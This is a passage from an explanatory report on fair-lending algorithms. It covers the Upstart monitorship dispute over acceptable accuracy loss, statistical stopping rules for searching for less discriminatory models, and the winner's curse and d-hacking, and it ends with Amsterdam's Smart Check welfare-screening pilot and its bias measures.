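| Annual return on the loans | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |
| Identifying people who will default | About the same | Misses more of them, but wrongly flags fewer others |

Model 2 gave Black applicants the largest improvement of any alternative within 10 points of the baseline, and it also met the stricter limit of 5. Model 4 was outside the 10-point range, so Relman Colfax would not have recommended it, but the firm did not rule it out entirely because its error was within the wider range.

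Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, so its higher error score may come mostly from predicting early repayment less well. It may also come from small differences in predicted risk that change a loan's price but not whether the model labels someone a likely defaulter. In either case, there was little sign that using Model 2 would lead to more loans to people who could not repay.

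The monitor gave little weight to the lower profit figures for both models. The calculation assumes that the baseline's predictions are correct and counts every disagreement with them as the alternative's mistake. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, though Model 4 overpredicted them the least. Some of the extra loans might therefore turn out better than the calculation assumes.

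The costs and benefits would also fall on different companies. Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so it would gain directly from either alternative. The banks and investors that fund the loans would bear any loss, and if they lost enough, they could put their money elsewhere.

Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. The agreement called for a report every four months, but the third came ten months after the second, and by then Upstart had replaced the baseline. Relman Colfax later said that the safeguards for Upstart's confidential data had made testing much slower. Relman Colfax also had not checked whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, so the model had not passed every condition. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method, including the 68% range, to its current and future models.

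### Comparing two models on the same loans

Upstart objected to the range. When it considers replacing a model, it makes a paired comparison: it trains the old and new versions on the same folds and looks at the difference in their error on each fold. The monitor's test is unpaired, because it compares the alternative's average with a range calculated from the baseline alone.

These invented error scores show how the two tests can disagree:

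| Fold | Baseline | Alternative G | G minus baseline | Alternative H | H minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 504 | +4 | 530 | +30 |
| 2 | 520 | 526 | +6 | 500 | −20 |
| 3 | 480 | 485 | +5 | 515 | +35 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | +5 | 490 | −20 |
| 5 | 490 | 495 | +5 | 515 | +25 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | +5 | 510 | +10 |

The baseline's errors have a standard deviation of 15.8, so the standard error is 15.8/√5 = 7.1. G's average is only 5 points higher than the baseline's, so G is within the monitor's range.

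But G is worse on every fold. The baseline's errors vary because some folds are harder than others, and those folds are harder for G too. Subtracting one model's error from the other's on each fold removes this shared variation. The average difference is 5, about 16 times its standard error of 0.3, so G is almost certainly less accurate on loans like these.

The monitor's test is not always more lenient than a paired test. H fails the monitor's test because it is 10 points worse than the baseline on average, outside the range of 7.1. But H beats the baseline on two of the five folds, and the average difference has a standard error of 12.3, so a paired test could not rule out that H is just as accurate. That doesn't show H is as accurate, because with only five folds it could plausibly be more than 40 points worse.

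The example also shows a weakness in the monitor's argument that Upstart had already accepted the whole range. A lender that accepts errors between 480 and 520 from a model that averages 500 has not agreed to an average of 505. G's errors vary too, and its worst result, 526, is higher than the baseline's worst. If G's disadvantage persists, the lender will bear the extra error in both good years and bad.

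### Does a measurable loss matter?

Relman Colfax replied that a paired test can detect a difference too small to matter to the business. With enough data, it could find that an alternative is a hundredth of a point worse, which no lender would notice. A loss of accuracy measured on past loans may also disappear when the economy and the applicants change.

Upstart usually replaces a model only if the new one is at least one point better, because a smaller gain doesn't justify the cost of the update. As a rough guide, if every point is worth about the same, the 4.8 points that Model 2 loses are worth nearly five one-point updates. That loss isn't negligible, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would last.

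The monitor's main evidence on that question came from testing models on loans made after the training period. The monitor trained a simpler baseline and an alternative with smaller disparities for Black borrowers, both on about four years of Upstart's loans from before December 2018. It then tested both models on loans from 2014 to 2018 that were kept out of training, and on loans from the first three months of 2019.

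The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on the held-out loans from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.4 points higher on the 2019 loans. When the monitor split the 2019 loans into five parts, the alternative was more accurate than the baseline on two of them. This supports the view that an accuracy loss within the 10-point range can nearly disappear once the model is in use.

Relman Colfax advised caution for three reasons. It used a single simplified model instead of Upstart's full system. It knew the outcomes only of loans Upstart had approved. It also chose which inputs to remove using data up to early 2021, so information from the test loans leaked into the design of the alternative. The monitor could not tell whether the leak affected the result. Since the leak involved both sets of test loans, it does not obviously explain why the gap nearly closed on only one of them.

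The test was also small, covering only the quarter directly after the training period. A difference of 0.4 points across five parts does not rule out a larger loss in other quarters. Relman Colfax did not report whether the alternative was still fairer on the 2019 loans. In the IBM study, fairness often worsened when the data changed, so a lender would also need to check whether the alternative stays fairer on new loans.

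Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's work, made the case more bluntly in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). He said a lender is "probably kidding" itself if it expects half a percentage point on a development metric to decide whether it makes a profit. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, cited the subprime mortgage crisis as a warning about lenders that stop caring whether borrowers can repay. That concern applies more to Model 4 than to Model 2, which identified defaulters as well as the baseline did.

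### The impasse

By the final report in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly everything else the monitor recommended. It tested for disparate impact before every model update, used 0.90 as the trigger for a search, and applied the other conditions for choosing an alternative. But it refused to accept an error within the baseline's 68% range as good enough.

Upstart said its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors that fund its loans are highly sensitive to errors. It argued that a traditional bank might be able to accept a looser standard, but a company that sells predictions could not.

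Relman Colfax answered that requiring equal accuracy would rule out nearly every fairer model. Developers tune the baseline to do well on one error score, so an alternative that also has to reduce disparities will usually do a little worse on that score. If no loss is acceptable, a company can run an elaborate search every time and almost never change its model, and the monitor warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

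Neither side could cite a court ruling on the question. The monitor based its standard on how it thought a court would probably rule, and acknowledged that a court might instead require an alternative model to match the baseline's measured accuracy.

Upstart proposed two other ways to reduce disparities. One was a special purpose credit programme, which federal rules allow for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered lower interest rates to certain applicants based on their neighbourhoods. The monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they were not in a position to endorse or help design it.

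The other was a new search method called adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that tries to detect applicants' groups. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use it to reduce approval disparities only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, Upstart would generally use a more traditional search. The monitor recommended using adversarial debiasing in that range too, if it worked.

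In a joint statement with the advocacy groups, Upstart (2024) said its measures would "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. The monitor had not checked this claim, and neither side published the figures others would need to check it.

### A limit set in advance

Upstart and the monitor were partly answering different questions. Upstart's test shows whether the alternative is less accurate than the baseline. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss was large enough to matter, but its range measures how much the baseline's errors vary between folds, which is a poor guide to how much accuracy the business can give up. Both tests also become stricter as the number of folds grows, for reasons unrelated to the cost of an error.

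A lender could instead keep the paired comparison and decide in advance the largest loss it will accept. Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one. The 95% interval for G's loss runs from about 4 to 6 points, so G passes if the lender's limit is 7 points and fails if it is 3. H fails at either limit because its interval runs from 24 points better to 44 worse. More folds would narrow these intervals without changing the limit.

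Someone still has to choose the limit on lost accuracy, and a lender that opposes any change could set it at zero. But a regulator could point to the losses the lender already accepts from drift, an argument that vendors made to Black and colleagues. Relman Colfax described lenders that apply the same limit, such as a 5% fall in a performance measure, to losses from drift and losses from adopting a fairer model. Upstart could also have asked its partners whether they would accept a return 0.45 percentage points lower, the estimated drop for Model 2 if the whole loss persisted.

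### What has happened since

Upstart now describes its approach in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. It first trains a model for accuracy alone and holds that model's predictions fixed. It then trains a separate model to adjust those predictions, keeping them close to the originals while preventing an adversary from detecting a protected characteristic. Because the adjustment is separate, Upstart can see how it changes each prediction.

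The company says this makes its models significantly fairer with "minimal accuracy loss", but gives no figures for either. If Upstart does adopt models that are slightly less accurate, it no longer insists on equal accuracy, and it disagrees with the monitor about how much loss is acceptable. Upstart also says that removing inputs reduced accuracy without making its models meaningfully fairer, and that tuning settings helped only a little. The monitor found Model 2 by varying both inputs and settings, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile without the confidential results.

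An outside test of the new method would be useful for two reasons. An adversary that fails to detect group membership may be too weak a model to find information that is still there. Adversarial training also did worst overall in the comparison by Taufiq and colleagues, though sampling error may explain much of that.

Upstart's *The State of Fair-Lending Testing* recommends that regulators define an acceptable loss of accuracy for a more inclusive model, a number Upstart and the monitor could not agree on. It also suggests an approval ratio of, say, 0.8 as the trigger for further testing, which is looser than the 0.90 Upstart adopted under the monitor. The final report had also called for guidance from regulators on when an alternative is good enough. The CFPB's 2026 change to Regulation B instead removed the test that made this a legal question for most personal loans.

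Upstart's *Fair lending* says the company still searches for fairer models and shares its test results with its lending partners. It reports more than $61 billion in loans by June 2026. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* compares the company's model with a hypothetical traditional credit model and says Upstart's could approve more applicants in 2025, including more Black and Hispanic applicants.

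Such a comparison cannot show whether Upstart could use a fairer version of its own model. Approvals can rise for every group while the gap between groups widens. In an earlier comparison that Upstart gave the CFPB, approvals rose by 23% to 29%, depending on the group. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of one group and 32% of another, a ratio of 0.80. If approvals rise by 29% in the first group and 23% in the second, the new rates are 51.6% and 39.4%, and the ratio falls to 0.76.

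Upstart is also about to become a lender itself. Law360's *Upstart Gets OCC's Conditional Approval For Bank Charter* reports that the federal regulator of national banks has conditionally approved its application for a bank charter. Pape's *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (2026) says that Upstart's bank will become the main originator of its loans, but other companies will continue to buy them. Upstart will therefore still have to satisfy investors who care about accuracy.

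Pressure to look for fairer models may now come mainly from the states. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up its enforcement of laws against discrimination in lending and housing.

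## How many alternatives to train before stopping

A lender and a regulator can agree on how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model and still disagree about how long the lender must look for one. The lender can always train another model, and the next might have a smaller gap between groups. Richard Pace, who blogs about AI in lending, complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". A few of the firms that Black and colleagues studied already train thousands of candidates.

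*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law should require a reasonable search, because a lender can hardly call its model necessary if reasonable effort would find an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. But US officials have not said how much effort is reasonable. They have addressed the cost of adopting an alternative, though without setting a clear limit. The housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative.

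### A rule for stopping

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) treats retraining as a series of random draws. The lender runs the same training procedure repeatedly, changing something at random each time, such as the seed or the sample of training records. It discards models that are not accurate enough and keeps the one with the smallest gap so far.

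The lender also specifies c, the cost of one more model, and b, the value of reducing the gap by one unit. It may stop when the expected reduction from one more model is no more than c/b. If a model costs $5,000 to train and validate, and narrowing the gap by one percentage point is worth $10,000, the lender should continue while it expects another model to narrow the gap by more than half a point.

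That expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the current best, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender knows neither number, but it can put an upper limit on both. The improvement cannot exceed the current best gap, because a gap cannot fall below zero. After t models (t at least 2), the limit on the chance of an improvement is

p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

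where δ is the risk of error the lender accepts, for example 0.05. After 60 models, p is 0.11. A standard calculation would give 0.05, but it is valid only if the lender decided on exactly 60 models in advance. A lender that checks after every model has many opportunities to stop after an unlucky run, when better models are still easy to find. The larger limit allows for this. With 95% probability it holds at every step at once, so it stays valid however long the search runs.

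The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose c, b and δ.
2. Train a model, check that it is accurate enough, and measure its gap.
3. Record the smallest gap so far.
4. Calculate p and multiply it by the largest possible improvement.
5. Stop if the result is below c/b. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the smallest gap settles early at 6 points and the lender requires an expected gain of half a point.

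| Models trained | Limit on the chance of an improvement | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 13% | 0.8 points |
| 86 | 8.4% | 0.503 points |
| 87 | 8.3% | 0.498 points |

The lender stops after 87 models, but it could stop earlier if it could defend a stronger assumption. If smaller gaps are no more common than larger ones, the average improvement is at most half the current best gap, and 38 models are enough. If the lender knows this procedure never produces a gap below 4 points, it needs only 23.

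The result depends heavily on c. Hays and colleagues put their own computing cost at about $0.00004 per model. At that price, a lender that valued a one-point reduction in the gap at $1 would have to train about 2.7 million models before it could stop with a best gap of 6 points. A sensible c therefore has to include the cost of staff time spent checking each model, which a reluctant lender could exaggerate.

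A regulator can also work backwards from the decision to stop. A lender that stops after 10 models with a gap of 6 points can show only that the next model is expected to reduce the gap by less than 2.6 points. The regulator can then ask whether training one more model would cost as much as a 2.6-point reduction is worth.

### The credit and housing experiments

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three prediction tasks: income in the Adult dataset, employment in Alabama, and mortgage lending in New York. They measured the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else. For each task they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models of each type on random parts of them, and used the full dataset to calculate each model's true gap. They repeated this for 45 draws.

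The gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. The true expected gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

A real lender could not stop that early, because it would not know the true gain. The algorithm generally trained tens more models before stopping, and even more for logistic regression and for all the mortgage models. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the average improvement from the data instead of assuming the worst case. This did not help, because the lender then has to split its 5% risk of error between two estimates.

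Based on the averages, retraining one type of model is probably not the best use of the lender's time. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Algorithm | Income gap | Employment gap | Mortgage gap | Mortgage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) | 73.4% |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) | 74.8% |
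| Gradient boosting | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) | 78.0% |

On the mortgage data, switching from logistic regression to boosting narrows the average gap by 10.6 points and raises accuracy by 4.6 points. A retrained logistic regression would match boosting's average gap only if its gap were five standard deviations below the average for logistic regressions. If the gaps follow a bell curve, fewer than one retrained model in a million would have a gap that small.

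This supports starting with a horizontal search across types of algorithm, as Samad and colleagues recommend. Their framework builds on Lee and Floridi's 2021 proposal to judge a model's fairness relative to the other available options instead of against an absolute standard. A lender first quantifies its aims, such as wider access to credit and less harm to minority borrowers. It then trains several types of model, looks for inputs that stand in for race, and plots the candidates against each other to choose one. Samad and colleagues present this as a minimum search for organisations with few resources.

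The stopping rule can cover a search across several types of algorithm if the training procedure picks the type at random. Otherwise, it shows only that retraining one type further is not worthwhile. Hays and colleagues note that a regulator might even object to a lender that trained a million models when a hundred would have been enough, since the effort could have gone into better features or data.

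These numbers may not apply to a large lender, which might have millions of records and thousands of features. With more data, retrained models should differ less and take more compute to train, and both would justify stopping sooner.

### Why the smallest measured gap is too small

Suppose a lender trains 60 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and that each measurement has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest of the 60 measured gaps will average about 7.7 points, so the lender can report a reduction of more than two points even though the true gap is still 10. The model with the smallest measured gap is the one whose error was most favourable, an effect called the winner's curse. The effect grows with the number of models. The smallest of 6 measured gaps averages 8.7 points, and the smallest of 1,000 averages 6.8.

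The invented lender is worse off, because with 1,000 test applicants per group, the errors in its measured gaps are about 2 points. The smallest of 60 measured gaps would then average 5.4 points, so the model with that gap would appear to meet a 6-point limit that none of the models actually meets.

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen model again on a test set that played no part in the search. Its measured gap will then average 10 points, the true value. If the lender dislikes the result and resumes the search, it will need a new test set, because the old one has now influenced the search. Setting records aside also leaves fewer for the search, and halving that number makes each error about 40% larger.

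A lender without spare records can widen its margin of error instead. For one model chosen in advance, the upper 95% limit is 1.6 points above the measured gap. To cover all 60 models at once, the limit has to be about 3.1 points above the measured gap. A measured gap of 7.7 then has a limit of 10.8, which is above the true value.

Lenders usually test every candidate on the same people, so the errors are correlated. If the sample contains unusually weak applicants from group 2, every model's gap looks too large. With a correlation of 0.75, the smallest of the 60 measured gaps averages 8.8 instead of 7.7. But the shared part of the error, which has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, moves all 60 results together, so retraining cannot reveal it.

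Laufer and colleagues measured how well the results of a search carry over to new data. They retrained models up to 100 times, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on another. On the Adult data, this narrowed the gap for every type of model. Decision trees improved most, by 4.5 points compared with the average candidate. Random forests improved by a point or less, but their utility also rose. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset where the gap was already tiny, no improvement was statistically significant.

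The chosen model was often not the fairest on the fresh data. On Adult, it was the fairest 73% of the time for decision trees, but only 30% for random forests retrained with new seeds. On German Credit, the figure was below 2% for every method, hardly better than the 1% chance of picking the fairest of 100 models at random. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer than the one it deploys. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this, which some scholars have proposed.

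The stopping rule has the same problem because it uses measured gaps. Hays and colleagues assume that the winner's curse stays the same or grows as the search continues, so that the true gain is no larger than the measured one. (Their printed inequality is reversed, apparently by mistake, since the proof needs this version.) In their tests, the true gain should have exceeded the limit in at most 5% of searches. It exceeded the limit in 38% of searches for random forests on the employment data, and in up to 48% for models trained with a fairness constraint. On the mortgage data it almost never did.

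They blame the failures on their test set-up, which used a finite pool of models in place of an endless supply. That may be right, since the limit hardly ever failed when they used true gaps instead of measured ones. Until someone tests the rule in a more realistic setting, though, a lender should not present the rule's 95% guarantee to a court as established.

### Can anyone show that no fairer model exists?

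A lender might try to settle a dispute by proving that its model is the fairest possible, and a person suing might try to disprove this by producing a better one. Laufer and colleagues show that producing one is too easy if the court looks only at past data. Someone who knows the outcomes can write a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and everyone who has applied since the model went into use. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones, but it provides no useful way to judge future applicants.

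They conclude that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap on people it has not yet seen. No formula can determine this, because a court has no fresh test set. The court would have to consider, for example, whether the alternative is far more complex than the original and so more likely to have memorised the data. It would also have to decide which records to use. If two models looked identical during development, data on later applicants may show that the one the lender did not deploy was fairer, but the lender could not have known that when it chose.

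Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a fairer, equally useful model exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can grow very rapidly with the number of kinds of applicant. The proof builds on the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up exactly to a target. This is a weak reason not to search, though, because a fast method can get as close to the optimum as the lender likes if it knows each kind of applicant's true chance of repaying. Real lenders do not know these chances, so in practice they are limited more by data than by computing power.

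For simple models, an exact search is sometimes possible. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) search all linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of their features is high enough. They use an optimisation program to find the weights that minimise the difference between groups in the share of good risks refused. The new model must not refuse a larger share of good risks than the current one, or approve a larger share of bad ones.

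The program tracks the smallest gap it has found and a floor that no linear model can go below. When the two meet, the search ends, and no linear model can have a smaller gap on those records. If the floor is close to the current model's gap, the lender has evidence that no linear model would be much fairer. With a one-hour limit, the program reached a conclusive answer in 14 of 18 audits.

The search found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and in 15 of them the gap was also smaller on new data. But the improvements often shrank on new data. Across the six audits of German Credit, the average reduction fell from about 10 points to 2. Each of these six searches used only about 200 records, and an exhaustive search on so few records picks the model that best fits their peculiarities.

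The business conditions can also fail on new data. In one German Credit audit, the alternative approved 29% of bad risks on the audit records, compared with 31% for the original model. On new records it approved 62%, compared with 34% for the original. Gillis and colleagues advise returning to development after finding such a model, rather than deploying it. A negative result applies only to linear models with the same features and records.

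### Seeds and splits chosen to look fair

A developer can hide a large gap by retraining a model with many seeds and reporting the result with the smallest gap. To outsiders, this looks much like an honest search, and developers can also do it by accident. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) compares it to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until it yields a significant result.

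In one experiment, researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to equalise approval rates for men and women. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test records. Logistic regression had an average gap in approval rates of 20%, about twice that of any other type, but its gap on its best split was 6.7%, smaller than the best result for any other type. On German Credit, its average gap was 9.2% and its smallest was 0.8%. A company that reported only the best split could therefore make the type of model with the largest average gap look like the fairest.

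Reporting the average over several splits would expose this. The three researchers also recommend that developers record every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. The stopping rule fits well with these recommendations because it already requires a fixed procedure and a count of every model. An outside reviewer could then rerun the procedure, or test the chosen model on records the developer has never seen.

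Those records should come from the places where the lender will use the model. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in Boston's central county and tested them in a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in the central county, 1.0%, but its gap rose to 5.9% in the more rural area, where another type of model did better.

Changing the metric is harder to guard against than changing the seed. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) finds that safeguards against p-hacking also help when someone manipulates results within one metric, but that defences against switching between metrics to get a better result are still at an early stage. *One Model Many Scores* proposes a multiverse analysis, which scores the model under many combinations of reasonable evaluation choices to show how much the results vary. A developer using this method can still leave out an inconvenient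 option, but has to do so openly.

### Different decisions from equally good models

A longer search also produces more models that give the same person different decisions. A loan applicant rejected by the chosen model may learn that an equally accurate model would have approved her. In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) argue that she has grounds to ask for the better outcome, especially if the lender chose between the models arbitrarily. They compare this to the presumption of innocence, under which a court that lacks convincing evidence decides in favour of the accused.

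A lender that approves everyone whom at least one model approves will lose accuracy. Suppose three models each approve 60 people who will default, including 20 whom all three approve and 40 whom only that model approves. The lender would then lend to 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 defaulters instead of 60. Sokol and colleagues found such losses on three real datasets, particularly with flexible models, and every further candidate can add to them.

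The refusal would be just as arbitrary if the lender had trained only one model, because a different seed could still have changed the decision. The lender just would not see the disagreement between models. Choosing the candidate with the smallest gap at least gives the lender a reason for its choice, although that reason is about groups and may mean little to the person refused.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how developers can use the freedom to choose between models and still justify individual decisions. A lender could send applicants to a loan officer when the candidate models disagree about them, though the officer's decisions may also have a fairness gap. Another option is to allow only simpler models, which leaves fewer models to disagree.

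The lender could also combine all the candidates by vote. Decisions would then depend less on any single seed, but the combined model's gap would probably be near the middle of the candidates' range, so the lender would lose much of what it gained by searching for the smallest gap.

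## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: a fairer candidate that failed in use

A model chosen for its small gap between groups may show a larger gap in use, as Amsterdam found in 2023. The city had spent several years building Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications for errors and fraud. The city measured the model's bias and corrected it until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But in a live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, and the city abandoned the model.

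Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had already investigated welfare algorithms in other European countries. Lighthouse produced the Amsterdam investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave Lighthouse the model and the code, and ran the journalists' tests on records that the city could not legally share. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the events behind the figures.

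### What the model did

Amsterdam's caseworkers check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

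Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see which facts had raised an applicant's score. The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, sets out a procedure in which one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

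The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned mostly from people caseworkers had already found suspicious. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If staff had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to wrongly flag that group more often too.

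Smart Check was biased even though it left out sensitive inputs such as age and gender. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that biases often arise because a model uses this kind of information.

### Four measures of the same flags

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
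| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

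The figures imply that staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data to be worth investigating. The model flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 209 of them correctly, and 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 354 of them correctly. So it made more wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants, but also many more correct ones. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, where the groups' base rates also differed.

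The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigations harm people who have done nothing wrong, and it wanted every group to bear the same amount of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. But if that rate is higher for Dutch applicants, the city is investigating them on weaker evidence, which could also count as unequal treatment.

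The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city has to check only the applications that the model flags. To calculate the rate, it would also have to find out how many unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them.

However, the false positive share can make a gap look small. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not worth investigating:

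0.2586 × 0.530 = 0.137 for Dutch applicants, and 0.4388 × 0.403 = 0.177 for non-Dutch applicants

Among people with nothing to investigate, the model was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The difference was 29% on the city's measure, which divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including those who warranted investigation.

If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70% and changed nothing else, the model would have been fair by the city's own measure. But the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, and the gap in the false discovery rate would have nearly doubled, from 6 points to 12.

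### The caseworkers as a candidate

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged, so it could treat the existing process as another candidate. Organisations rarely make this comparison before they deploy a model.

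After seeing the results, the city retrained the model with reweighing, the correction used in the IBM study, to reduce the bias against people with a non-Dutch or non-Western nationality. It did not correct for sex or any other characteristic.

| Process | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, by almost 100% | Men, by 14% |
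| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The reweighted model was the best of the three candidates on the city's chosen measure of nationality bias when tested on past applications. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim was still in the entry after its last update in September 2025, although the entry now lists the model as out of use.

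But the correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. The city later told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Reweighing was always likely to improve one measure and worsen another, because it gives a model no new information about applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but that is too strong, since better prediction can narrow several gaps at once.

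### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, though the journalists say it began in June. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law article that draws on the city's final evaluation.

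That is 26% of applications, compared with about 7% under the old process. The two figures are not fully comparable, because employees went through a six-question checklist before passing on a flagged application and could decide against an investigation. Even so, Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance of one uncovering a problem barely changed. The city had wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem.

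The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt also reports that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. The two accounts may differ because a longer list finds more incorrect applications in total, even if each flag is no more likely to be right. But such a list would also contain more false positives, so at least one account must be wrong or use "false positive" differently.

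The number of people flagged matters as well as the gap between groups. Suppose half of all flags were wrong. If the caseworkers flagged 7% of people, they wrongly flagged 3.5%, and if the model flagged 26%, it wrongly flagged 13%. If the model wrongly flagged 13% of every group, there would be no gap on the city's measure, but people in every group would have been better off with the caseworkers. A city that limits the gap therefore also needs to limit the share of people wrongly flagged in any group.

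### Why the gaps may have changed

The simplest explanation for the extra flags is that the threshold was too low. The city had trained the model on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. Among Dutch applicants, the first model flagged 44% of those who deserved investigation and 26% of those who did not. If only 7% of applicants deserved it, a model with these rates would flag about 270 people in 1,000, and only 31 of those flags would be right. The pilot's flags were apparently right much more often than that, but the example shows how a threshold that works on past investigations can flag far too many ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

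A lower base rate does not easily explain why the nationality bias reversed. In the example where the false positive shares were equal, the false positive rates were 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. If only 7% of each group deserved investigation and those rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would be 24% and 32%. That gap would be against non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in the pilot was against Dutch applicants.

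Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected the groups unequally. Nobody has published evidence of what changed in Amsterdam.

Chance could also explain the difference, because the pilot was small. If half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a difference of 22% would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 of 791 women and 92 of 791 men. That is a gap of 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 points in women's favour to 5.8 points against them. On these assumptions, the model might have had no bias against women.

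The reversal by nationality is also smaller than it sounds, because it compares two different models. The first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. The reweighted model showed almost no gap on past applications, then a gap against Dutch applicants in the pilot. Chance can produce that shift more easily than a full reversal.

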